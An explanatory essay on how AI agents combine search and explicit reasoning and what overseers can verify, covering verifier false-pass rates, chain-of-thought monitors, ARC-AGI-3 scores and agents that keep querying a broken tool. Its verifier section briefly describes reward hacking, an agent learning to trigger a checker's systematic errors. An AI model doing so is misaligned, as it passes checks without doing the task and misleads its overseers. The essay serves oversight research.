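# Brute-force search and explicit reasoning in AI agents: what overseers can verify, understand and anticipate

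## Search, explicit reasoning and what an overseer needs to know

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model picks an action (such as running a command or opening a file), a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next action. Agents do hard tasks partly by explicit reasoning and partly by search. Explicit reasoning means steps, written in readable language, that give reasons for the next step or for the answer. Search means producing many candidates and keeping those that pass a check. The verifier is whatever does the checking, such as a test suite, a scoring program, a crash detector, a proof checker or a person. Brute force is search in which little guides the choice of candidates.

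Someone responsible for an agent's work can inspect the grounds for an answer reached by explicit reasoning, but knows only that an answer found by search passed a verifier. That result is only as reliable as the verifier. How much an overseer loses by not having grounds to inspect depends on the task, and for some tasks it is almost nothing.

Most of the readable reasoning is chain of thought, the text a model writes before it acts or answers. In their survey of reasoning agents, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) split each step into a thought z, which the model produces from the history h, and an action a, which depends on both, so that π(z, a | h) = π(z | h) · π(a | h, z), where π stands for the model's probabilities. Only the action affects the outside world, and the model does not have to write the thought out. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*,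 argue that long chains of reasoning have to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. This is the main argument for using a chain-of-thought monitor, a model that reads the text and flags suspect behaviour. The transcript is the stored record of a run, including its actions, tool results and, if someone keeps it, its chain of thought.

### One task, solved twice

In an old Chinese puzzle, the task is to find a number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

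One can derive the answer. The number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 7, so it is 2 more than a multiple of 21 and can be written as 2 + 21k. Since 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, 2 + 21k leaves the same remainder as 2 + k. That remainder has to be 3, so k is 1, 6, 11, and so on. The smallest answer is 23, and the others follow at intervals of 105.

One can also find the number without any insight, by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on and doing the three divisions each time. The first number that passes is 23.

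Search and reasoning can be combined. Someone who tries only numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 7 tries 2, 9, 16 and 23. Someone who has done the first half of the derivation tries only 2 and 23. Each piece of reasoning shortens the list of candidates. Pure search and pure reasoning are the two ends of a range, and real agents nearly always fall between them.

If we drop the division by 5 from the verifier, the search halts at 2, which is wrong. The output is just a number and a pass, so a reader would have to inspect the verifier to find the gap. If a derivation had the same gap, a reader could notice from the text that the condition on 5 never comes up.

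### Inside one run or across many

Search can happen within a single run. *LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a target of 10, one solution is 5 + 4 = 9, 3 − 2 = 1, 9 + 1 = 10, 1 × 10 = 10. The paper's method has the model score every available move, take the best and queue the rest. At each later step, the model chooses whether to continue or to abandon the current path and take the best move from the queue.

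They compared the model-directed search with three standard procedures. Breadth-first search kept the five most promising positions at each depth, best-first search always expanded the position with the highest score, and Monte Carlo tree search used a fixed constant to balance high-scoring branches against neglected ones. The model-directed search did better on the harder puzzles and used less computation, especially with the stronger of the two models. A fixed rule for abandoning a branch is easy for an overseer to state and rerun. When a model makes that decision, it may give a written reason, but no one can read the rule in the code.

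Search can also run across many separate attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on real GitHub issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, where each attempt was a complete agent run. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each. With 250 independent attempts per issue, at least one passed the tests on 56% of them, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. The models are long out of date, but the set-up is still common.

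Here the model reasons within each run, while the search is done by the scaffold, the program around the model that launches runs, supplies tools and passes results along. An overseer who reads only the winning transcript will see what looks like one engineer fixing one bug, but not the 249 other attempts or the rule that selected this one.

### How often a search succeeds

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so N tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is

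1 − (1 − p)^N.

An agent that gets a task right once in a thousand runs on average (p = 0.001) has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 runs, since 0.999^1,000 is about 0.37. Reaching 95% takes roughly 3,000 runs. An agent that will almost certainly fail a single trial can therefore be likely to succeed at least once if someone can run it enough times, so a single trial is a poor guide to the outcome of many.

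The formula tends to overestimate success, though, because tries are seldom independent in the way it requires. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. With p = 0.27, the formula gives a 96% solve rate after ten tries. Using each problem's measured solve rate instead gives 61%, because the model solves some problems within a few tries but almost never solves 44 of the 128, where extra tries hardly help. The gap is larger in older data from Brown and colleagues, where Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample each and 7.1% with 10,000 samples. With p = 0.0002 for every problem, the formula would give about 86%.

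Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits how much adding a second model helps. Iyengar found that two models' solve rates on the MATH problems correlated at 0.80, and that 26 of the 500 issues in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had been solved by none of the 175 submitted systems.

Dependence between attempts can also help the searcher. Brown and colleagues kept their attempts isolated and suggested that access to earlier attempts might improve later ones. Once an agent can read why its last hundred candidates failed, its chance of success per attempt, p, is no longer what it was at the start. A forecast from early attempts can therefore be too low as well as too high.

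### What the verifier lets through

All this counts a search as successful when a correct candidate exists somewhere in the pile. Something still has to pick it out.

Let f be the false pass rate, the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts, and suppose for simplicity that every correct candidate passes. Out of 100,000 candidates with p = 0.001, 100 are correct, and all of them pass. Of the 99,900 wrong ones, a verifier with f = 1% lets through 999. The accepted pile then holds 1,099 candidates, and about 91% of them are wrong. In general the wrong share is

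f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p)).

With f = 0.01%, about ten wrong candidates pass and the share drops to about 9%. The remainder puzzle provides an exact test of the formula. Among any 105 consecutive numbers, one is right, but the check that leaves out the remainder for 5 accepts five (2, 23, 44, 65 and 86 in the first block), so 80% of the numbers it accepts are wrong. The formula gives the same result with p = 1/105 and f = 4/104.

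The second formula doesn't include N, but weak verifiers still tend to fail in long searches, because people search for a long time when p is small and the formula depends on the size of f relative to p. On a task that an agent solves half the time, a test suite with f = 1% is fine, because only about 1% of what it accepts is wrong. On a task that the agent solves once in a thousand tries, the same suite is nearly useless. The search ends early because an attempt passes about every 91 tries, and that attempt is usually wrong.

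The two formulas combine. Write s = p + f(1 − p) for the chance that a single candidate passes. Iyengar proves that if the system picks at random among the candidates that pass, it ends up with a correct one with probability (p/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), again on the assumption that correct candidates always pass. For p = 0.001 and 1,000 tries:

| False pass rate f | Share of accepted candidates that are wrong | Chance that the search ends with a correct answer |
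|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 43% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 61% |
| 0 | 0% | 63% |

More tries would raise the last three figures in the right-hand column but not the first, which has already reached its ceiling, p/s. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that on programming benchmarks, resampling cannot lower a verifier's false pass rate, so no number of tries can lift a weak model past the ceiling. In one of its examples, a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also turned every number into an integer, and it passed because the standard tests contained only integers.

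Stroebl and colleagues also explain why accepted answers get worse as a search continues, even though each try is independent of the others. Using figures for Llama 3.1 8B on the HumanEval benchmark, they treat 58% of tasks as easy (87% of tries correct) and 42% as hard (13% correct), with a verifier that passes a quarter of wrong programs. Under 4% of accepted programs are then wrong on easy tasks, compared with 63% on hard ones. A single rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, so programs accepted late in a search come mostly from hard tasks. When they assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and that computation is free, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models tested.

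*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for the wrong share and looks for this pattern in mathematics. It groups problems by how many attempts a model needed before any answer passed, and human experts rechecked a sample of the passes. The experts judged 28% of the passes wrong on problems that took two attempts, 35% at three or four, and 49% at five to eight. The paper describes many such passes as lucky guesses, with right answers but broken logic. Brown and colleagues graded 105 chains of thought on grade-school word problems and found over 90% of them sound. Those problems were easier, which may fully explain the difference, but it is still a reason not to assume that a wrong share measured on one task applies to another.

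Even for a fixed set of tests, f varies with the model that writes the programs. On HumanEval's tests, Iyengar measured an f of 1.5% for wrong programs by a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% for those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models' passing programs are wrong more often, because that share also depends on p. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, and the ones it does make are presumably closer to right and harder to catch. Both p and f are then higher, and the share of its passing programs that are wrong can still be lower.

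In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) collected error rates from 58 studies. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule that compared final answers accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a language model in the same role accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. They distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the candidate being checked. An agent can learn to trigger a systematic error, or find one by chance and keep the result. Passing a check without doing the task it is meant to verify is called reward hacking.

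The distinction also determines whether a second check helps. If a candidate must pass two checks with independent 1% false pass rates, the joint false pass rate is 0.01%, and that alone would cut the share of accepted candidates that are wrong from 91% to 9%. The gain is far smaller, if there is any, when judges share a blind spot. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of 11,015 wrong mathematics answers, and taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, so whether extra verdicts help has to be measured in each case.

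### Three questions for an overseer

The auditability of an agent's work is the extent to which an overseer can verify a result, understand why it holds and how the agent found it, and anticipate what further runs will produce. An overseer can sometimes do one of these without being able to do the others, as an episode in number theory from well before language models shows.

Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to a fifth power. In 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin ran a direct computer search and found

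27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.

Anyone can verify the equation with pencil and paper, since both sides come to 61,917,364,224. They found it by searching and reported it in a two-sentence paper, but the search doesn't explain why these numbers work and their neighbours don't. The result was also little help in anticipating the next one. The second solution whose terms share no common factor came thirty years later, and mathematicians still know only four.

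By contrast, Noam Elkies found a counterexample to Euler's claim for fourth powers in 1986 by relating the equation to an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic curve on which known rational points generate new ones. His method gives a reader a counterexample to check, a reason it exists, and a procedure for producing infinitely many more.

So a perfect verifier answers the first question but may not help with the other two. Readable text doesn't guarantee an answer to them either. A chain of thought can be plausible and wrong, and Korbak and colleagues stress that even an accurate one is an incomplete picture of the computation behind an answer. But a correct account of the reasons, which a search doesn't supply, would let someone predict the next find. For an agent that looks for security holes, the overseer may well care most about the third question, since verifying one hole does little to predict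 how many more the next thousand runs will find.

### Witnesses and empty searches

The Lander–Parkin equation is a witness, meaning an object that proves a claim by itself once somebody checks it. An input that crashes a program is another. Whether the finder reasoned, guessed or tried a billion cases doesn't affect the verdict on a witness, because the check tests the claim itself. A test suite checks only some consequences of a program's being correct, so a brute-force search for a program that passes can return an incorrect one.

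"We searched and found nothing" comes with no such object. In 1988 Roger Frye, using techniques that Elkies had suggested, searched by computer and found

95800^4 + 217519^4 + 414560^4 = 422481^4,

the smallest counterexample for fourth powers. The equation is a witness. The word "smallest" is a claim about every case below it, and to accept it an overseer needs evidence that the search was complete: a definition of the space, a valid argument for each block of cases the program skipped, and a record that it really ran the others. The test must also never reject a true solution. A fault in any of these produces the same output as an honest empty search, namely nothing. One partial safeguard is to plant known solutions and see whether the search recovers them. The remainder puzzle has the same structure in miniature, since "23 works" takes three divisions to check and "nothing below 23 works"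 takes either the 22 failures or the derivation.

False rejections therefore matter a great deal here, though they do little harm when a search can try again. Brown and colleagues ran the test suites of 122 competitive programming problems on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. On 35 of the problems, some of those solutions failed.

Failure after repeated sampling from a model is even weaker evidence that no answer exists, because sampling does not systematically cover the space. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand attempts will all fail 37% of the time. A thousand straight failures rule out, at the 95% confidence level, only a success rate above about 0.3%. That rate is specific to the agent and the task, so a low rate does not show that no answer exists. Eight Pythia models made 10,000 attempts at each programming problem in Brown and colleagues' set and solved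 none, though people had solved these contest problems.

Some approvals also mean only that a search for errors found none. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on the use of language-model agents in economic theory, describes a protocol in which one model attacks the claims of another. The verifier's failure to break a claim in the attempts it made does not certify the claim. If both models rely on the same flawed lemma, the error goes undetected. A false claim may also pass if its numerical check used only one random seed and happened to succeed on it.

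If a mathematical claim such as "no counterexample exists" has a formal proof, a program can check the proof step by step, and nobody has to trust the search that produced it. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, does this. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not say what its author intended. They cite an audit of five benchmarks of formal statements that reported 4,833 problems, including statements that were vacuously true and statements that nobody could prove. A person therefore still has to read the formal statement to check that it expresses the intended claim.

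## Three tests of whether agents search or reason

An agent's answer seldom shows how the agent reached it, and researchers disagree about how much its written reasoning shows. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a team at Apple called such reasoning an "illusion of thinking", and that models that write out their reasoning later won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experiments can instead study behaviour, by counting the moves an agent makes in a game it has never seen, comparing a model's solutions with and without the ability to run code, or observing when an agent gives up on a tool it has called useless.

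### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs benchmarks of how AI systems cope with novel tasks, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move, by pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. No one tells the player what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that ten members of the public tried each game, and a game was eligible only if at least two of them finished it.

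A brute-force program won a 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark in the series, solving about 20% of the tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers decided that random play should not win a level more than once in 10,000 tries. They were more lenient with opening levels, and random play wins the first level of one game, ls20, once in 355 tries.

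The scoring makes such tries expensive. Let h be the human baseline for a level, which is the number of moves that the upper-median player needed among the first-timers who finished it, and let a be the number of moves that the agent takes. The level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)^2.

An agent that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. (The paper's prose puts the ceiling at 115%, but the formula squares 1.15 and so allows 132%.) Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the game score is

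E = min((1 + … + k)/15, (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + 3·S₃ + 4·S₄ + 5·S₅)/15),

with S = 0 for any level that the agent does not complete. The benchmark score is the average of E over all the games. An agent that completes three of the five levels at the human pace scores 40%, and one that completes the same three in twice as many moves scores 10%.

Official runs also stop once an agent has used five times the human number of moves on a level. An agent that finished every level just before that point would still score about 4%. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4%, GPT-5.4 at 0.2% and Grok 4.20 at 0.1%. Scores this low mean that the models failed to finish most levels, not just that they were slow.

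Much simpler programs had done better in a preview competition in the summer of 2025, which scored entrants on three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small image-processing network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, mapped the screens it had seen and the moves that connected them, and scored 6.71%. The paper describes both as exploring as widely as possible in the hope of hitting a winning combination by chance. The preview and the March test used different hidden games, so the percentages don't compare directly, but StochasticGoose got further in its games than the best language models of early 2026 got in theirs.

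That changed within months. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's own way of managing long conversations. For November, ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, without stating the setup. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Fable's 97.7% therefore presumably comes from an adapted setup too.

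| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% (presumably) |

### Where the search takes place

The two setups differ in what they keep from earlier turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the problem the company found in July. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6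 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers such general-purpose settings fair, unlike scaffolds built for the benchmark.

The score counts only moves that change the game. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, it doesn't count reasoning or any code that runs outside the game, so an agent can consider a hundred plans between two moves without affecting its score. At its maximum reasoning effort on the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That rules out blind trial and error inside the game, but the agent may still have done plenty of trial and error outside it.

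ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For each game, it wrote programs that read the board, modelled the rules and searched for a route to the goal. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with a maze solver, added programs for combat and for the patrols, and wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. The search ran on the agent's own copy of the game, where wrong moves don't affect the real one. How well this works depends on whether the copy is right, and the agent has to work out the rules from a handful of real moves. So the agent reasons to build the copy and may use brute force to search it, and we can't tell the two apart from a move count.

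Weaker models can play this way too. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize of the year to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. The official test gives models no tools, but the foundation acknowledges in its paper that a model could be using its provider's tools behind the interface, where testers can't see them.

GPT-6 Astra does best when it carries over material that outsiders, including overseers, can't read. On the standard setup, its memory consists of terse but legible notes. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. On the adapted setup, the provider also preserves a reasoning state that ARC Prize cannot see. Scores at different effort settings suggest that this hidden reasoning doesn't account for all of the 37-point gap between the setups. With reasoning effort set to "none",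 the model scored 35.2% on the standard setup and 96.7% on the adapted one. There should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the gain must come from something else, perhaps better summaries of past moves. Oddly, "none" also beat "low" on the standard setup, by 35.2% to 17.5%, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the notes, which are preserved.

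An agent's reasoning, when available, can reveal errors that its score does not show. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays with the help of coding agents and checked the findings by hand. In the game ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleports its character. The level was forgiving enough that the error didn't matter, but the second level required pushing and matching shapes, and the run never recovered. Someone who had read the reasoning might have expected this failure, which the first win alone gave no reason to expect. GPT-5.5, however, did not return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that prompts for explanations. The text ARC Prize read for that model therefore does not come from the runs it scored.

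Two other explanations of the scores have little to do with search or reasoning. The first is familiarity, since a model that recognises a type of puzzle needs few moves, however it chooses them. The designers believe that models had seen a lot of material resembling ARC-AGI-1 and 2, because Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' colour codes in its reasoning when the prompt didn't mention them. They made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones to prevent such familiarity, but training on many invented lookalike games could still help.

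The other is perception. The subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* states that perception, not planning, governs ARC-AGI-3. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception was not the bottleneck, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when it used a scaffold from Duke University. But that scaffold let the model run code on past screens, which could help it perceive the board as well as plan. On another game, the same model scored 0% with and without the scaffold. The comparison shows that the right scaffold can raise scores enormously, but not whether it helped with perception, planning or both.

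### Contest mathematics with and without code

Running a search in code is a sensible way to win a game, because winning is the whole task. In mathematics, the reasoning behind a correct answer often matters too. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) examined what happens to that reasoning when a model can run Python. The study collected 1,679 competition problems for which GPT-5 judged code useful but not sufficient, and tested models on 1,000 of them. Two authors labelled a sample of 40 candidate problems, and both agreed with 76% of GPT-5's selections, so the set may include a fair number of problems that code alone can solve.

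Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted the problems with and without code. They included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and all are now old. The researchers then graded the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. They measured how many steps of a reference solution were missing, had GPT-5 pick the solution with fewer errors from each pair, and ran a small model trained to grade individual steps. The averages were:

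| Measure | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Reference steps missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Solution preferred by GPT-5 | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Step-grading score | 76.7% | 71.1% |

So models with code gave more right answers but somewhat worse arguments. They made fewer arithmetic errors but more errors of logic, and they relied more on unsupported assumptions. The paper calls this decline in reasoning tool-induced myopia, meaning that the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute.

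The results behind these averages varied considerably by model and by measure. OpenAI's o4-mini gained 19.3 percentage points in accuracy, while GPT-4.1-mini lost 1.3. GPT-5 more often chose the solutions written with code for two models, o4-mini (narrowly) and Claude Opus 4 (by 58.6% to 41.3%), which also had the largest accuracy gains. But Claude Opus 4's score from the step grader fell from 77.9% to 57.8%. I would not put much weight on any one of these measures, and the small average differences in missing steps and preferences could easily change with another judge.

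The examples are more persuasive. One problem asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that split into three pairs so that the product of one pair plus the product of another equals the product of the third. With code, Gemini 2.5 Flash began by hand, worked through three of the possible pairings and found the set from 6 to 11, since 6·9 + 7·8 = 10·11. It then wrote a script to try every pairing for each starting number up to some bound. The script found two more sets:

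- 1 to 6, since 1·2 + 3·6 = 4·5
- 2 to 7, since 2·5 + 3·6 = 4·7

The model gave all three solutions and wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". The answer is correct. Anyone can check that each set is a solution, but the search doesn't prove that there are no others, because the script tried only finitely many of the infinitely many cases.

A short argument closes the gap by bounding the smallest number, n. The largest possible product of a pair is (n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20. The smallest possible sum of two products uses the four smallest numbers and pairs the smallest with the largest, which gives n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2. A solution therefore needs 2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20, or (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, so n is at most 6. For each n, there are 15 ways to form the pairs and three choices for the pair that stands alone, so only 6 × 45 = 270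 equations remain, and the script had presumably tried them all. Enumeration was a good way to do most of this proof, but the proof also needed the bound on n.

Another example in the paper comes even closer to a proof. A "lame king" moves like a chess king but cannot move vertically, and the problem asks how many cells it can visit on a 7 by 7 board, starting from a corner and never repeating a cell. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered 43. It wrote that every move changes the column by one, but then justified the upper limit by citing a "sharper" count that it never carried out. From the fact it had already written, the limit follows by counting cells. The king alternates between odd and even columns, and the even columns contain only 21 cells, so it can visit at most 22 cells in the odd ones, for a total of 43.

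An outsider can infer from such a solution that the written argument does not support the whole claim. It is harder to tell whether the model lacked the argument or left it out, because providers hide much of their models' reasoning and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues could grade only the final solutions. When one added sentence told GPT-4.1 to treat code results as hints and derive the solution mathematically, the judge preferred the new solutions to the ordinary code-assisted ones in 52.7% of pairs. Accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the model's 24.6% without code. The model had therefore left out some of the reasoning from habit, and that habit seems to have produced some of the extra correct answers.

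Selection may also account for part of the decline. Because the researchers graded only correct answers, a model with code is also graded on problems it could not solve without code. If it solved those by enumeration, the average quality of its arguments would be lower even if code had changed nothing on the other problems. Problem difficulty may similarly explain why the gap widened as models made more code calls, since harder problems may cause both more calls and thinner proofs. The researchers also read ten solutions from each model, picked as especially suspect, and found that code replaced reasoning in 54% of them. The rate among all correct solutions is probably much lower.

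### When to stop searching

Running a script too long wastes a little computing time, but an agent that keeps querying a broken tool may never answer. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied this in seven agents, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and several open models. The agents used a search tool over a set of ten paragraphs to answer questions that required facts from two of them. They had eight actions, one of which was to give the answer. In some runs the experimenters made the tool fail silently by replacing every result with a paragraph from an unrelated question. In others the tool recovered after one to three failures, so an agent that gave up on it at the first bad result would also be at a disadvantage.

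After each result, the experimenters asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation whether the result had been useful, so the agent itself never saw the question. Every model whose judgments they recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, yet usually searched again. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions, and Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292. The agents often had something to gain by answering. When the scaffold forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it answered 114 of 284 questions correctly from memory.

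The share of correct answers does not show why an agent stops. Three small open models got about as many answers right, or more, when the prompt stated their limit of eight actions as when a rule forced them to stop after five useless results. But with the stated limit, they mostly answered on the eighth action. When the limit was doubled to sixteen, they waited until the sixteenth, so they were stopping because of the limit rather than because their searches were failing. They also made roughly twice as many tool calls on a failing source without getting more answers right.

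To separate the clock from the evidence, Zhang and colleagues compared agents at the same step with different histories:

Δ = P(answer | every result so far useless) − P(answer | latest result useless, an earlier one useful).

Here the agent itself judges which results are "useless" or "useful". An agent that stops at a fixed time has Δ = 0, and one that stops because useless results have piled up has a positive Δ. Without help, all four open models with a reported Δ had a negative value, between −0.02 and −0.11. This could simply mean that agents answer sooner when they have useful evidence, which is reasonable. But a separate statistical model that allowed for this still found that each additional useless result lowered the small models' chance of stopping to answer by 0.01 to 0.02.

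The researchers tested several innocent explanations for why the agents kept searching. One was that the agents expected further searching to pay off. When asked, some overestimated the value of continuing and others did not, and Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. Another was that the agents thought they were not allowed to answer from memory. Giving them permission barely affected two of the small models and made the third answer early whether or not the tool was about to recover. A third was that the agents lost count of useless results, but showing them a running total did not make them use it to decide when to stop. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt worked only in part, and only for some models.

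A reasoning mode did not fix the problem either. With it, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing tool, compared with 11% without it. This is weak evidence of good judgment, because in runs where the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered before seeing any real results on 47% of questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose unaided stopping partly followed the evidence, and it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the forced stop would have applied.

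One explanation these experiments leave open is that failed work itself keeps an agent on its path. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that had a record of dead-end searches with agents that had matched neutral text. It suggests that the dead-end work kept agents on an unproductive path beyond any effect of context length. This would fit the running count's failure, since the count adds a number to the record without removing the failed work.

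The study is limited because the failures it tested were artificial, most of the controls used small open models, and an answer from memory can be out of date. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, but in their own document and not with an outside registry, and they defined Δ after seeing earlier results. They then retested the predictions based on Δ on 300 new questions, and all nineteen tests passed. The basic pattern also held when the tool returned paragraphs on the right topic that lacked the needed facts, though agents then recognised the failure less reliably and stopped somewhat more often.

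Someone reading the transcript can use an agent's written judgment to assess the evidence, but not to reliably predict its next action. The open models' stated reasoning agreed with the answers from the copied conversations at 87–96% of decision points. Yet even after stating five times that the results were useless, most of these agents were most likely to search a sixth time. An overseer could predict an agent's behavior better by knowing its action limit, or by having the scaffold decide when it stops. When the scaffold removed every option except answering after five useless results, average success rose by about 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and anyone could read the stopping rule in the code.

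Other agents stop searching too early. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes research agents that tended to settle on the first defensible mechanism and write their report after one shallow pass. In one run, an outside loop rejected a result that looked finished and made the agent try combinations it had skipped. The original baseline still came out best. Agents may persist with a search tool and rush a research project for different reasons, so an overseer can't assume that an agent that searches too long in one setting will do so in another.

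## Programs evolved against a score: AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer

In evolutionary program search, the scaffold determines which candidates are kept and when the search stops, and the language model only proposes changes. The scaffold stores a population of programs, picks one, prompts the model to edit it, runs the result and stores it with a score. Programs with high scores are more likely to be picked for later edits. Because the verifier returns a number instead of a pass or a fail, the search continues after its first success to find a better program.

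AlphaEvolve's forerunner, Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), evolved better rules for packing items into bins and programs that built record-sized cap sets (sets of points in a certain kind of grid, with no three on a line), as *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) recounts. AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines using millions of samples from small models, whereas AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines using thousands of samples from stronger models, which are also given more context. AlphaEvolve therefore relies less on brute force, though it still discards most of what it generates.

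### One turn of the loop

The user writes a scoring function and a starting program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that the model may edit. Each turn then has six steps:

1. The scaffold draws a parent program from the database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has supplied.
3. A model writes edits, each consisting of a block of old code and its replacement.
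4. The scaffold applies the edits to produce a child program.
5. The scorer runs the child, often on easy tests first, and gives it one or more scores.
6. The scaffold adds the child and its results to the database.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the top scorers, so that the population doesn't become copies of one idea. Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones.

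The model reasons explicitly at the third step. In the paper's image classifier example, it writes that the network has only three blocks and that more capacity would let it learn more complex features, and then makes the change. But whether the child program survives depends on its score, not on whether the rationale is sound. Users can optionally have another model grade qualities such as simplicity and add the grade to the score.

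### Results that anyone can check

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on over 50 mathematical problems where the goal is to find an object with some extreme property, such as a dense packing. AlphaEvolve matched the best known object on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

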